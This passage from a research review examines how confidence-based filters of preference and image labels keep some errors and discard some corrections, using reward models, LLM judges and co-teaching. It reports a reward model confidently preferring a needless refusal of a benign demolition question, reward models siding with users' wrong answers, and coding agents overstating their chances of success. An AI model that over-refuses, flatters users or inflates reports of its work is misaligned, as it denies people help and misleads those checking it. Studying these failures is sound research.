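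As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose 10 percent of an evaluator's pairs fall in a blind spot, where signed confidence follows a bell curve centred on −0.5. The curve for the other 90 percent is centred on 1, and both curves have a standard deviation of 1.

| Threshold | Coverage | Accuracy overall | Accuracy in the blind spot | Share of remaining mistakes that come from the blind spot |
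|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 79% | 31% | 33% |
| 1 | 51% | 90% | 18% | 60% |
| 2 | 15% | 95% | 9% | 85% |

The remaining mistakes become less like random noise because more of them share a cause. Someone looking only at overall accuracy would miss this and think the filter was working very well.

Real evaluators do fall below 50 percent on some kinds of pair, as four of the five reward models in *BiasReducer* did on pairs where style and preference conflict. If their signed confidence on these pairs is roughly bell-shaped, keeping only the confident ones would lower agreement further. The bell shape is a guess, and the theorem doesn't cover every shape. On Waterbirds and CheXpert-device, the worst groups started above 50 percent but had a long tail of confident mistakes, and their accuracy rose and then fell as the less confident predictions were dropped.

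Accuracy above 50 percent also doesn't stop the gap from widening. Jones and colleagues prove that a filter can match the neutral comparison at every threshold only if the worst group has enough borderline cases in proportion to its error rate. If the evaluator is wrong on 30 percent of one group and 10 percent of the rest, signed confidences close to zero must be at least three times as common in that group. A blind spot doesn't meet this condition, because the evaluator is weak there without being unsure.

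Training the models to minimise the loss on the worst-performing group removed most of the disparities. Filtering by confidence then improved accuracy on the worst groups in all five datasets, at close to the neutral rate. This suggests that the disparities come more from the model's uneven accuracy than from filtering itself. But this training method requires a group label for each example, which a developer can't supply for a blind spot nobody has noticed.

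### Above the threshold in a reward model

*CAMEL* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports the figures needed to work out how many of a reward model's mistakes are made with high confidence. The model first gives a one-word verdict on which of two answers is better. Its confidence is the difference between the log-probabilities of the two possible verdicts. If this is at least 5, the verdict stands. Otherwise, the model writes out its reasoning and decides again, a step called reflection.

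A difference of 5 corresponds to a probability of 99.3 percent, so if the model's percentages were accurate, it would be wrong on fewer than 1 in 100 of the pairs above the threshold. The table gives the actual error rates of the one-word verdicts on three benchmarks. RewardBench broadly tests chat, reasoning and safety. RM-Bench tests whether the model notices subtle errors and avoids being distracted by style, and JudgeBench consists of difficult pairs where one answer is objectively correct.

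| Benchmark | Pairs above the threshold | Error rate above | Error rate below | Share of all mistakes above | Confident mistakes that reflection would repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 67.3% | 3.0% | 19.0% | 25% | 10 of 61 |
| RM-Bench | 58.7% | 12.5% | 37.3% | 32% | 385 of 877 |
| JudgeBench | 33.9% | 22.9% | 42.9% | 21% | 8 of 48 |

The column on the share of all mistakes is calculated from the three before it. On RewardBench, confident mistakes make up 0.673 × 3.0 = 2.0 percent of all pairs and unsure mistakes make up 0.327 × 19.0 = 6.2 percent, so about a quarter of all mistakes are confident.

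Confidence clearly helps predict mistakes here. Error rates are about two to six times as high below the 99.3 percent confidence threshold as above it, and Zhu and colleagues saw accuracy rise with confidence in six other models. Yet between a fifth and a third of the mistakes are above the threshold. On JudgeBench, the model is wrong on more than one in five pairs above the threshold, and differences in taste can't explain that because JudgeBench's labels reflect objective correctness.

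We can put these error rates into the earlier formula for the share of a small-loss filter's discarded labels that are corrections. Suppose outside labels are wrong on a random 25 percent of pairs, which is within the range that Gao and colleagues give for real preference data. Of the labels that contradict the model above the threshold, about 8 percent would be right at RewardBench's error rate, 30 percent at RM-Bench's and 47 percent at JudgeBench's. RM-Bench and JudgeBench are deliberately difficult, so ordinary preference data is probably closer to the RewardBench figure. On difficult material, though, a small-loss filter could be discarding nearly as many corrections as bad labels.

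Reflection increases the share of remaining mistakes that are confident, because the model reflects only on pairs it is unsure about. At the default threshold, the whole system has error rates of 5.8, 15.1 and 32.9 percent on the three benchmarks, and confident mistakes make up 35, 49 and 24 percent of those errors. These shares become 27, 41 and 25 percent with the slightly different accuracies in Zhu and colleagues' main results. Zhu and colleagues also forced the model to reflect on its confident mistakes, which corrected 44 percent of them on RM-Bench but only about 16 percent on the other two benchmarks.

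Three types of confident mistake recur, and Zhu and colleagues give an example of each:

- **Excessive refusal.** A user asks how best to destroy an old building on their own property. One answer refuses and suggests renovation, while the other explains permits, asbestos checks and demolition contractors. The model prefers the refusal with a confidence of 5.62. When forced to reflect, it argues that "destroy" might imply something unethical, and it keeps its verdict.
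- **Style and scope.** A user asks what to make with dough and cheese. The benchmark prefers a list of recipes with ingredients and baking temperatures. The model prefers a longer menu of ideas without instructions, at 6.87, and reflection doesn't change this. A reasonable person might side with the model here, so some of RM-Bench's confident mistakes may be disputes about the label.
- **A slip in a long calculation.** Two answers to a chemistry question agree up to the last step, where one takes a fourth root incorrectly. The model picks the wrong one at 7.50, or 99.94 percent. This time reflection finds the error.

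A stricter threshold doesn't remove these mistakes. At a threshold of 7, the system would reflect on 90 percent of JudgeBench, and the chemistry verdict would still stand. The refusal example is the most worrying of the three for training because the model seems to have learned a rule (treat "destroy" as dangerous) that would produce the same mistake on many other prompts.

The evidence is more encouraging for scores given to single answers. In *Policy Filtration for RLHF to Mitigate Noise in Reward Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) generated ten programs for each of 164 coding problems and compared a reward model's scores with how often the programs worked. Very high and very low scores were more reliable than middling ones. R², a measure of fit where 1 is perfect, was 0.886 for all the programs and 0.952 for only the best- and worst-scoring program for each problem. When they kept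 only the best-scoring program, as many developers do, R² fell to 0.454. Part of that drop is expected, because R² tends to fall when the scores span a narrow range. They also calculated R² from averages over groups of programs with similar scores, which can hide individual programs that score high but don't work.

### Where confident mistakes come from

Random label noise probably doesn't cause most confident mistakes. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped the labels on 30 percent of the pairs in four preference datasets and trained reward models on the result. The models kept 79 to 95 percent of their original accuracy. More noise pulled their probabilities toward 50 percent instead of making them confidently wrong. The Bradley-Terry formula predicts this. If everyone prefers answer A and 30 percent of the labels are then flipped at random, the best-fitting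 probability of preferring A is 70 percent, which is a reward margin of only 0.85. Mistakes with a margin of 5 probably have some other cause, such as systematic label noise or a shortcut the model learned.

Several kinds of reward model error could persist at high confidence. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on questions that each model could answer correctly, adding a wrong answer suggested by the user. The models preferred the user's answer in 24 to 63 percent of cases, and two of the five did so more than half the time. Accuracy also dropped by an average of 22.6 percent when the correct answer began with an admission of uncertainty, and results differed by 2 to 28 percent depending on the order of the options. These win rates don't show how confident the models were, but the errors all depend on content or presentation.

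Fein and colleagues tried to remove some of these biases by finding directions in each model's internal activations that correspond to features such as length, and subtracting them. This reduced the length and uncertainty biases, and the position bias in three of the models, with little loss of general accuracy. It didn't work for agreement with users, because the correction also made the models less likely to agree with users who were right. All five models also gave slightly higher or lower scores to text in the style of particular language models, which could matter when an evaluator filters answers written by a model from its own family.

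Longer work can be even harder to evaluate. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), three models current at the end of 2025 attempted 100 software tasks, and each estimated the chance that its solution was correct. Tests determined whether it was. After reviewing the finished code, GPT-5.2-Codex estimated a 73 percent chance of success on average, but its actual success rate was 35 percent. Gemini 3 Pro estimated 77 percent and achieved 22, and Claude Opus 4.5 estimated 61 percent and achieved 27. Across all models and methods, 62 percent of the estimates for failed tasks were 0.7 or higher.

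Raising a filter's threshold can compensate for overconfidence only if the model tends to give successes higher estimates than failures, and these models ranked them poorly. A randomly chosen success had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure 58 percent of the time for GPT-5.2-Codex, 55 percent for Claude and 51 percent for Gemini, where chance would give 50 percent. A self-labelling filter that kept the solutions these models were sure about would therefore have kept mostly failures.

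Asking the reviewer to look for bugs cut the share of failed tasks given at least a 70 percent chance of success from 72 to 45 percent. In one example, a reviewer gave a one-line fix an 85 percent chance, while a reviewer told to look for bugs noticed that another part of the program would discard the new field and gave it 25 percent. For Claude and Gemini, estimates fell more on failures than on successes, although with 100 tasks this could be due to chance. For GPT-5.2-Codex, they fell by about the same amount on both, which makes the percentages more accurate but doesn't help rank successes above failures. Kaddour and colleagues got better-calibrated numbers from that model by rescaling its original estimates.

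### Judges that abstain

A language model acting as a judge can also decline to give a verdict when its confidence is low, and several recent methods choose the confidence threshold to guarantee a level of agreement with people. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, start with a calibration set of a few hundred pairs for which they know the majority human preference. They set a very strict threshold, such as 0.999, and count how often the judge disagrees with people on the pairs above it. From this count they calculate an upper limit on the true disagreement rate that allows for sampling error. They then lower the threshold step by step and keep the last value before the limit becomes unacceptable.

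Certifying that the judge reaches 90 percent agreement at a single threshold, with a 10 percent chance of being wrong, takes at least 22 labeled pairs above the threshold and no disagreements. Certifying 99 percent agreement takes 230.

Trusting the judge's own percentages works much worse. Jung and colleagues aimed for 90 percent agreement on a set of summaries and repeated the experiment with 1,000 random splits of the data. Accepting every verdict that GPT-4-turbo gave a probability of at least 90 percent reached the target in 42 percent of the runs. Their method, which starts with cheaper judges and passes unsure cases to stronger ones, reached it in 90.8 percent of the runs but gave a verdict on only 55.7 percent of the pairs. In *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026), the same rule with GPT-4 and a target of 85 percent missed the target in every run on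 two of the four datasets.

Better confidence scores let a filter keep more pairs. Jung and colleagues show the judge examples from several annotators, ask it to judge once as each annotator would, and average the results. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, this cut the typical gap between GPT-4-turbo's stated confidence and its actual agreement rate from 22 points to about 10. For Mistral-7B, a much smaller model, the original confidence scores ranked its verdicts slightly worse than chance.

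The procedure assumes that disagreement becomes rarer as confidence rises. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows that this assumption breaks down when the judge has to pick the best of many answers. The paper compares agreement rates at 20 thresholds and reports the share of threshold pairs in which the higher threshold has the lower agreement rate, so 0 is a perfect ordering and 0.5 is random. For Qwen2.5-72B judging summaries, the share was 0.14 with five candidates and 0.34 with twenty. A high score is therefore weaker evidence when developers sample many answers to a prompt and keep the best-scoring one than when they compare two. Having the judge first draw up a shortlist and then choose from it reduced the share of misordered pairs to 0.04 or less at each stage.

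These guarantees are still averages. A judge that disagrees with people on 80 of 1,000 verdicts meets a 90 percent target, even if all 80 are tip questions and it gets every tip question wrong. The guarantees also cover only agreement with people, so if the judge and the annotators share a preference for long answers, that counts as agreement. They apply only to new pairs that resemble the calibration set.

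Sending only the unsure cases for further checking doesn't catch the confident mistakes either. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) lets an unsure judge search the web for evidence before it decides whether to abstain, but a confidently wrong judge never runs the search. In Jung and colleagues' summary experiment, Mistral-7B settled 28 percent of the verdicts without a stronger model checking them.

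These methods depend on human labels that the judge had no part in selecting. If a developer first used the same judge to clean the calibration set, dropping the labels it disagreed with most confidently, no disagreements would remain above the threshold. The procedure would then certify the judge no matter how often it was wrong.

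## Experiments on classifiers trained with wrong labels

The small-loss filter comes from image classification, where researchers can add wrong labels to a dataset whose true labels they know and then check exactly which wrong labels a filter removes. The evaluator in these experiments is usually the network being trained, which selects its own training data as it learns. Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two public datasets that each have 50,000 small training photos, in 10 and 100 classes respectively.

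### Why a high loss suggests a wrong label

Networks tend to learn a common pattern before they memorise its exceptions. In *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained a network on CIFAR-10 after flipping 40 percent of the labels at random. Early in training, the network predicted the true class for many of the mislabelled photos. By the end, it had memorised the wrong labels.

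They also prove that a simple linear classifier does the same when it separates two clouds of points. As with preference pairs, an example changes the weights more when the gap between the prediction and its label is wider. At the start all the gaps are similar, so the correctly labeled majority determines which way the weights move. As the classifier learns the correct labels, their gaps close and the gaps of the wrong labels widen, until the wrong labels dominate the updates and the classifier fits them too. Before it fits them, a high loss is a fairly good sign of a wrong label.

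Wrong labels can be detectable very early in training. *LiLAW* (2025) reports a test on CIFAR-100 with half the labels flipped at random. After three epochs, or passes through the data, an existing score ranked a randomly chosen wrong label as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one 97 percent of the time.

Xia, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Regularly Truncated M-estimators for Learning with Noisy Labels*, set out the basic procedure for a single network:

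1. Shuffle the training data and draw a small batch.
2. Calculate the loss of each example in the batch, using the current network.
3. Keep the share R of examples with the smallest losses and ignore the rest.
4. Update the network on the kept examples only, then draw the next batch.
5. After each epoch, lower R until it reaches 1 − τ, where τ is the estimated share of wrong labels.

A common schedule is R = 1 − τ × min(T/T_k, 1), where T is the epoch and T_k is the epoch at which R stops falling. With τ at 40 percent and T_k at 10, the network trains on everything at first, on 80 percent of each batch at epoch 5, and on 60 percent from epoch 10. The network can train on an ignored example again if its loss falls, which isn't possible when a developer deletes pairs before training.

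The procedure needs an estimate of τ, which Xia, Lu and colleagues note is hard to get when errors depend on content. Taking the same share from every batch also assumes that every batch contains the same share of wrong labels. *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency* (2026) attributes the poor results of batch-by-batch selection on realistic data to this assumption.

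### When the rule provably works

Gui and colleagues prove that correct labels have smaller losses than wrong ones under certain conditions. Let T(i, j) be the probability that an example whose true class is i gets the label j, and suppose this depends on nothing but the class. A network that fits the noisy labels perfectly on average then gives label j a probability of exactly T(i, j) on every example of class i. Take two photos labelled "cat", one of a cat and one of a dog. Their losses are

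−log T(cat, cat) for the cat and −log T(dog, cat) for the dog

so the cat has the smaller loss whenever T(cat, cat) is larger than T(dog, cat). For this to hold for every class, each class's chance of getting its own label must exceed both its chance of getting any other label and any other class's chance of getting that label. A real network won't fit perfectly, but the order survives if its probabilities are off by less than half the difference between T(cat, cat) and T(dog, cat).

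The type of label noise affects how accurate a network's probabilities must be for loss to separate correct labels from wrong ones. Suppose a random 40 percent of CIFAR-10 labels are redrawn from all ten classes. The correct label then has a probability of 0.64 and each wrong one 0.04, which gives losses of 0.45 and 3.22. The network's probabilities can be off by up to 0.30 before a wrong label can have a smaller loss than the correct one. If 40 percent of cats and dogs swap labels instead, the losses are 0.51 and 0.92, and the probabilities can be off by only 0.10. If more than half of them swap, the wrong labels have the smaller losses. Gui and colleagues saw this reversal in their experiments.

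The theorem compares only examples with the same given label, so the method ranks losses within each class. It also averages each example's loss over training to smooth out fluctuations. In a test with 40 percent label noise between similar classes, ranking within classes raised the share of correct labels among the kept examples from 92.0 to 95.0 percent. The method did worse on CIFAR-100 when 40 percent of the examples in each class were given the next class's label. Only 69.7 percent of the kept labels were correct, compared with the 60 percent expected from random selection.

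Filtering greatly improved accuracy when the label noise was random. With half of the CIFAR-10 labels redrawn at random, ordinary training ended at 55.2 percent accuracy on correctly labelled test photos, and training on the selected examples ended at 87.9 percent. But the ordinary network had reached 84.9 percent at its best epoch, chosen with held-out data. Stopping there would have given most of the same improvement without discarding any labels.

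Larger networks may not need to stop training early. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs using 5,600 correctly labelled photos and 1,400 photos of cars with random labels. Smaller and shallower networks got worse at recognising new cats and dogs as they memorised the car labels. Larger, deeper networks did not, and reached their best accuracy after memorising every random label. The pattern was similar when the random labels were on cats and dogs instead of cars. For a simpler type of model, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová prove that training to the end can beat stopping at any earlier point if the part of the model that learns the shared rule and the part that fits individual labels are in the right balance. They leave open how deep networks reach this balance.

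If this result also holds for large reward models, removing random errors helps less than the older experiments suggest, so it is harder to justify a filter that also removes corrections. We can't conclude anything about systematic noise from this result.

### Random flips contain few blind spots

Most of these tests flip labels by class, regardless of the image. An airplane photographed over the sea is then no more likely to get the label "ship" than one on a runway. The network can't learn from these labels that airplanes over the sea are ships, and if it makes that mistake for some other reason, most labels on such photos contradict it. The standard benchmarks therefore leave out labeling errors that depend on the image, which matter most for blind spots.

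One step in Gui and colleagues' proof needs no assumption about the noise, so it also applies when errors depend on the image. It shows that a perfectly fitted network gives each label a probability equal to that label's frequency among examples of the same kind. Small-loss selection with such a network therefore picks the majority label among similar examples, which may not be the true one. If annotators call 70 percent of the airplanes over the sea "ship", the wrong label has a loss of 0.36 and the correct one a loss of 1.20, so the filter keeps the mislabeled images and drops the correctly labeled ones.

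In *Late Stopping*, Yuan, Feng and Liu (2023) compared random label noise with artificial label noise that depends on each image. They ranked 45,000 training photos, 40 percent of which had wrong labels, by loss and checked both ends of the ranking.

| Dataset and noise | Correct labels among the 10,000 smallest losses | Wrong labels among the 5,000 largest losses |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random | 92.7% | 91.5% |
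| CIFAR-10, content-dependent | 75.6% | 77.3% |
| CIFAR-100, random | 88.4% | 84.7% |
| CIFAR-100, content-dependent | 71.3% | 42.6% |

Drawing photos at random would give 60 percent in the first column of figures and 40 percent in the second. In the last row, the labels that a small-loss filter would drop first were hardly more likely to be wrong than any others, and more than half of them were correct. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the small-loss rule, because the losses come from a long training run in which the network had time to memorise wrong labels. Yuan, Feng and Liu prefer to rank each example by the epoch at which the network first predicts its given label several times in a row. In the same setting, 91.8 percent of the 5,000 examples learned last by this measure had wrong labels.

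Final accuracy is also lower when noise depends on content. In *Sample Selection with Uncertainty of Losses for Learning with Noisy Labels*, Xia, Liu and colleagues (2021) tested MentorNet, a single-network small-loss method, on CIFAR-10 with 40 percent noise. It reached 74.7 percent accuracy with random noise and 68.2 percent with content-dependent noise. In the *Late Stopping* comparison, MentorNet scored below ordinary training in all eight artificial settings, but those baseline figures come from other papers, so the set-ups may differ. Co-teaching, in which two networks select examples for each other, usually did better than MentorNet.

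Real annotators' errors are easier to filter than this might suggest. CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N replace the original labels with human annotators' labels. The hardest version of CIFAR-10N uses a wrong human label whenever any annotator gave one, which makes about 40 percent of the labels wrong. *Enhancing Sample Selection Against Label Noise by Cutting Mislabeled Easy Examples* (Yuan, Feng and colleagues, 2025) reports 80.0 percent accuracy on this version with ordinary training and 87.4 percent with the paper's selection method. On CIFAR-100N, the figures are 54.5 and 66.5 percent.

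A careful filter can keep most of the correct labels. Yuan, Feng and Liu's 2023 method cut the error rate of the human labels from 40 to 20 percent while removing only about 1 percent of the correct ones. On CIFAR-100 with artificial noise that depended on image content, it removed 8 percent of the correct labels. These figures are averages over the whole dataset, however, and the losses can fall mostly on a few kinds of image.

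### Correct labels that look wrong

Xia and colleagues point out that an example may have a large loss because its label is wrong or because it belongs to a group that the network has seen too rarely to learn. In the second case, filtering out the example makes the problem worse, because its loss is unlikely to fall if the network never trains on it.

Xia and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, by removing 99 percent of the training examples of the digits 0 to 4. These five digits then made up about 1 percent of the training set. After the researchers added noise to the labels, the same digits made up only 0.10 to 0.15 percent of the labels that MentorNet selected.

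Their own method gives rarely selected examples a trial. It ranks each example by

score = average of its recent losses − a bonus that is larger the less often the network has selected it

and selects the lowest scores. If a rare example has a correct label, its loss should fall once the network has trained on it, while the loss of a wrong label should fall more slowly. The bonus has to stay small, because wrong labels are also rarely selected and get the same help. One version of the method raised the rare digits' share to between 0.37 and 0.60 percent, still well short of their original share. At the lowest noise level, accuracy was nearly 30 percentage points above that of the other methods. On Clothing1M, a set of a million clothing photos with real label errors, it reached 71.4 percent against MentorNet's 68.4, in a single run.

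A filter can also create an imbalance between classes. CIFAR-100 has the same number of photos in each class, but Wei, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Bias in Sample Selection*, found that small-loss selection produced an unbalanced subset, which became more unbalanced as training went on. The network had higher losses on classes that were hard to tell apart, so the filter dropped more of their examples. With fewer examples, the network improved less on those classes, and the filter got worse at picking out their correct labels. The labels had been flipped purely at random, so filtering can remove hard cases even when the noise isn't systematic.

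More recent methods try to avoid this by watching how the network's predictions change during training. Pan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking*, explain that a fixed loss threshold drops correct labels on hard examples if it is strict and keeps wrong labels if it is lenient. They track the gaps between the network's confidence in the given label and in each of the other classes. If all the gaps tend to grow, they treat the label as potentially correct, even if its loss is still high.

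*On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) examines entropy, a measure of how unsure a prediction is, on photos of skin lesions. Entropy is calculated without looking at the given label, yet it stayed high for mislabelled photos throughout training and generally fell for correctly labelled ones. A confidence filter can therefore end up selecting on labels when the evaluator has trained on the pairs it scores. But entropy alone, like loss, could not reliably separate wrong labels from correct labels on difficult photos, so the paper combines it with a second signal.

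A small-loss filter removes the rare and hard examples from which the network would have learned to handle such cases. These aren't necessarily blind spots, since the network may just be unsure about them. Liu, Razavian and colleagues note that even the correctly labeled examples the filter keeps tend to be easy ones, from which the network learns slowly.

### Wrong labels that look right

Small-loss selection also keeps wrong labels that the network fits easily. Yuan, Feng and Liu looked at the CIFAR-10 photos that passed their filter with randomly flipped labels. In a ranking from lowest loss to highest, these photos had an average position of about 23,700 with their wrong labels and about 29,500 with their true ones, so the network fit the wrong labels more easily. Random flipping had given some unusual photos a label that happened to suit them.

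Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025) measured how much harm such labels do. They used CIFAR-10 with 40 percent content-dependent noise, which gives 20,000 wrong labels and 30,000 correct ones. They trained one network on all the data and counted a wrong label as learned when the network first predicted it in two consecutive epochs. They then split the wrong labels into five groups of 4,000, from earliest learned to latest, combined each group separately with the 30,000 correct examples, and trained new networks from scratch.

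All five datasets had the same error rate, about 12 percent, but the networks trained with the earliest-learned wrong labels were significantly less accurate than those trained with later-learned ones. A small-loss filter is also most likely to keep the earliest-learned errors, so a low error rate after filtering can be misleading.

The errors learned early were systematic, in that they often involved photos that resembled the wrong class. In a version with 20 percent noise, Yuan and colleagues used the network's internal representation to compare each mislabelled photo's distance from the centre of its wrong class with its distance from the centre of its true class. Of the wrong labels learned early, 53.8 percent were on photos closer to the wrong class, compared with 5.4 percent of the other wrong labels. Examples include a photo of an airplane against a background of sea, labelled "ship",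 and a photo with a mostly orange background, labelled "orange".

Their remedy, Early Cutting, uses the network from later in training to check the examples it learned early. It removes an example if the later network has a high loss on the given label, predicts a different label with high confidence, and has a loss that barely changes when the image changes slightly. The table shows results for networks trained on a selected 60 percent of CIFAR-10, which had 40 percent label noise before selection.

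| Selection method | Random noise: wrong labels left | Random noise: accuracy | Content-dependent noise: wrong labels left | Content-dependent noise: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By loss | 10.4% | 83.0% | 11.1% | 82.9% |
| By learning order | 4.6% | 89.4% | 12.5% | 83.1% |
| By learning order, with Early Cutting | 4.9% | 89.7% | 12.1% | 84.3% |

Selecting by learning order is much better than selecting by loss when the noise is random, but almost no better when the noise depends on content. In the content-dependent case, Early Cutting removed only 300 additional examples, 91 percent of which had wrong labels, and accuracy rose by 1.2 percentage points. When some examples of each class were mislabeled as one other class, only 46 percent of the additional examples removed had wrong labels, but accuracy still rose by about the same amount. Yuan and colleagues suggest that removing correctly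 labeled examples does little harm here because the examples a network learns early are often redundant.

But Early Cutting also relies on an evaluator, the same network later in training. It works if the network has by then learned to classify the image as an airplane. If the later network still confidently classifies it as a ship, the label "ship" has a low loss and stays. A correct label also produces a high loss and high confidence when the network is confidently wrong, so the method could remove that label. Yuan and colleagues warn that it could also remove correct examples from rare classes for a similar reason.

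A wrong label that gets past the filter once is more likely to get past it again, because training on it lowers its loss. Ji, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Jump-teaching* on CIFAR-10 with 80 percent random noise. When they applied the network's selections at every step, accuracy deteriorated badly during training. Accuracy held up best when they applied only half of the selections. Their method trains the network on selections it made in an earlier epoch, so a new error doesn't immediately reinforce itself.

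### From photos to preferences

Gui and colleagues' theorem also applies to preference pairs if one answer is truly better and annotators make mistakes at random. A pair has only two possible labels, so with an error rate of 25 percent, a perfectly fitted reward model gives the correct label a probability of 0.75. The loss is then 0.29 for the correct label and 1.39 for the wrong one. The correct label still has the lower loss if the model's probabilities are off by less than 0.25, or by less than 0.10 when the error rate is 40 percent. Pairs about arithmetic or simple facts may come close to meeting the theorem's conditions when the annotators are careful.

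However, many pairs have no single right answer. If 70 percent of people prefer a concise reply and 30 percent prefer a fuller one, the two labels have losses of 0.36 and 1.20, the same as "ship" and "airplane" in the earlier example. The losses would be the same if the 30 percent had been careless, or if only they had noticed an error in the popular answer. With photos, researchers can look up the true class to find out whether a label is wrong.

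Even if nobody was wrong, dropping the minority labels makes the data look unanimous, so the next reward model learns that no one wants the fuller reply.

On a blind spot, the filter both keeps wrong labels and removes correct ones. In the tip question, it keeps a label that prefers the long wrong answer, like the "ship" label on the airplane over the sea, and removes a label that prefers the correct answer, $6, like the label on a correctly labelled rare digit. Removing hard pairs can have other benefits, and Selective DPO does it on purpose, but a correction to a blind spot may look like any other hard pair.

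Reward models also differ from these image classifiers in that they start from a language model, not from scratch. But good earlier training may not protect a reward model from plausible mistakes. When Yuan and colleagues trained a network on only the 30,000 correctly labelled photos and then added the wrong labels, it still learned the plausible errors faster than the others. A developer who filters pairs using a finished reward model also can't take advantage of the early stage of training, because any shortcuts the model learned already affect its scores.

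Filters can remove many of the mistakes people make when labelling photos, which is a reason for some optimism. But photos may be an easy case, because a person who mislabels a blurry cat probably isn't making the same mistake as the network. By contrast, annotators and reward models can both prefer an answer because it is long or sounds confident. A good way to measure this difference would be to adapt Yuan and colleagues' five-group experiment to pairs with checkable answers. Researchers could sort the wrong labels by how early a reward model learns them and check whether the earliest are mostly cases where a long answer was preferred.

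## Whether a second model catches what the first one misses

A network that selects its own training data is unlikely to detect a confident mistake, because it drops the labels that would reveal it. Adding a second model can help if the two make different mistakes, because the second will keep some of the labels that the first would drop. Researchers have tried this with image classifiers since at least 2017, and more recently with language models as judges.

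### Two networks that select for each other

The best-known version is co-teaching, which Han, Yao and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Co-teaching*. It applies the small-loss rule with two networks:

1. Create two networks, A and B, with the same design but different random starting weights.
2. Draw a batch of 128 training examples and calculate each network's loss on every example.
3. For each network, pick the share R of the batch on which its own loss is smallest.
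4. Update A on the examples that B picked, and B on the examples that A picked.
5. After each epoch, lower R on the same schedule as for a single network, until it reaches 1 − τ at epoch 10.

If τ, the assumed share of wrong labels, is 45 percent, each network passes on about 99 of the 128 examples at epoch 5 and about 70 from epoch 10 onward.

Han and colleagues added wrong labels to datasets and tested the method on them. With random noise, a mislabelled example can get the label of any other class, while with pair noise it always gets the label of the next class. The table compares ordinary training, MentorNet (small-loss selection with one network) and co-teaching. The figures are accuracies on correctly labelled test photos, averaged over the last ten of 200 epochs.

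| Dataset and noise | Ordinary training | One network | Co-teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% random | 76.3% | 80.8% | 82.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 50% random | 48.9% | 71.1% | 74.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 45% pair | 49.5% | 58.1% | 72.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 20% random | 47.6% | 52.1% | 54.2% |
| CIFAR-100, 50% random | 25.2% | 39.0% | 41.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 45% pair | 32.0% | 31.6% | 34.8% |

With random noise, most of the improvement comes from selecting by loss, which a single network can do. On CIFAR-10 with half the labels wrong, a single network gains 22 points over ordinary training and the second network adds 3 more. With pair noise on CIFAR-10, the single network gains 9 points and the second adds 14. This is the most encouraging result in the table, because pair noise is a little closer to the errors behind a blind spot: mislabeled examples from a class all get the same wrong label. But with pair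 noise on CIFAR-100, co-teaching beats ordinary training by less than 3 points. With 20 percent random noise, an older method that estimates how often each class gets another's label, and adjusts for it, beat co-teaching on all three datasets in the study.

Co-teaching also depends heavily on τ. On MNIST's handwritten digits with 45 percent pair noise, accuracy was 66.7 percent with τ at half the true noise rate, 87.6 percent at the true rate, 97.9 percent at 1.25 times the true rate, and 69.5 percent at 1.5 times. The best of these settings dropped 56 percent of each batch when 45 percent of the labels were wrong, so at least one in five of the dropped labels was correct. Losing those correct labels did no visible harm on digits, where thousands of similar examples remain, but it could do a lot of harm if they belonged to a rare kind of preference pair.

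### Why the exchange might work, and why it wears off

Suppose network A mistakes airplanes over the sea for ships. If A selects its own data, it keeps the airplane photos wrongly labelled "ship", trains on them and becomes more confident in the mistake. In co-teaching, a second network, B, selects A's data. If B doesn't have the same bias, it keeps the photos labelled "airplane", and A trains on labels that contradict its predictions. Han and colleagues compare this to students checking exam papers, who find a classmate's errors more easily than their own.

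A second network gives incomplete protection even when it differs from the first. If network B selects a wrong label for network A, A learns from it and may then select similar wrong labels for B, so the error returns to B in two steps instead of one. Han and colleagues expect the error to shrink along the way, but they offer this as an intuition and leave the theory to later work.

A more serious objection is that the two networks become more alike as they train. At the start, they differ only in their random weights. Yu, Han and colleagues (2019), in *How does Disagreement Help Generalization against Label Corruption?*, measured the gap between the two networks' outputs on MNIST and found that it gradually closed during co-teaching. Once the networks agree, they pick nearly the same examples, so exchanging them has little effect and each network is in effect training on its own selections.

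A bias that both models share might get stronger when they select training examples for each other. Hsu, Luo and colleagues (2020) raise this worry about rare classes in *Improving Medical Annotation Quality to Decrease Labeling Burden Using Stratified Noisy Cross-Validation*. Early in training, both networks tend to have small losses on the common class, so each mostly selects common examples for the other. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024) caution in *Coordinated Sparse Recovery of Label Noise* that co-teaching may select examples that are too simple and too alike.

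### What a second opinion is worth

We can put numbers on this with the earlier example of 10,000 pairs. The first evaluator is confident on 7,000 of them and wrong on 350 of those, and 315 of the 350 have a label that corrects it. Now add a second evaluator that is confident on the same 7,000 pairs and also wrong on 5 percent. If e is the error rate of each evaluator and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

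P(second wrong | first wrong) = e + ρ(1 − e)

If the two evaluators' errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), the second shares only 5 percent of the first one's mistakes. If the correlation is 0.5, it shares 52.5 percent.

In co-teaching, the second evaluator selects the labels the first one learns from. If the second evaluator drops every label that contradicts its own judgment, the first still receives 299 of its 315 corrections when their errors are independent. It receives 150 when the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.5, and none when they make identical mistakes.

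Developers who filter a dataset once, before training, must choose whether to drop a label when either evaluator contradicts it or only when both do. The table shows how each rule affects the 6,300 correct and 700 wrong labels on the confident pairs, assuming that the annotators' errors are independent of the evaluators'.

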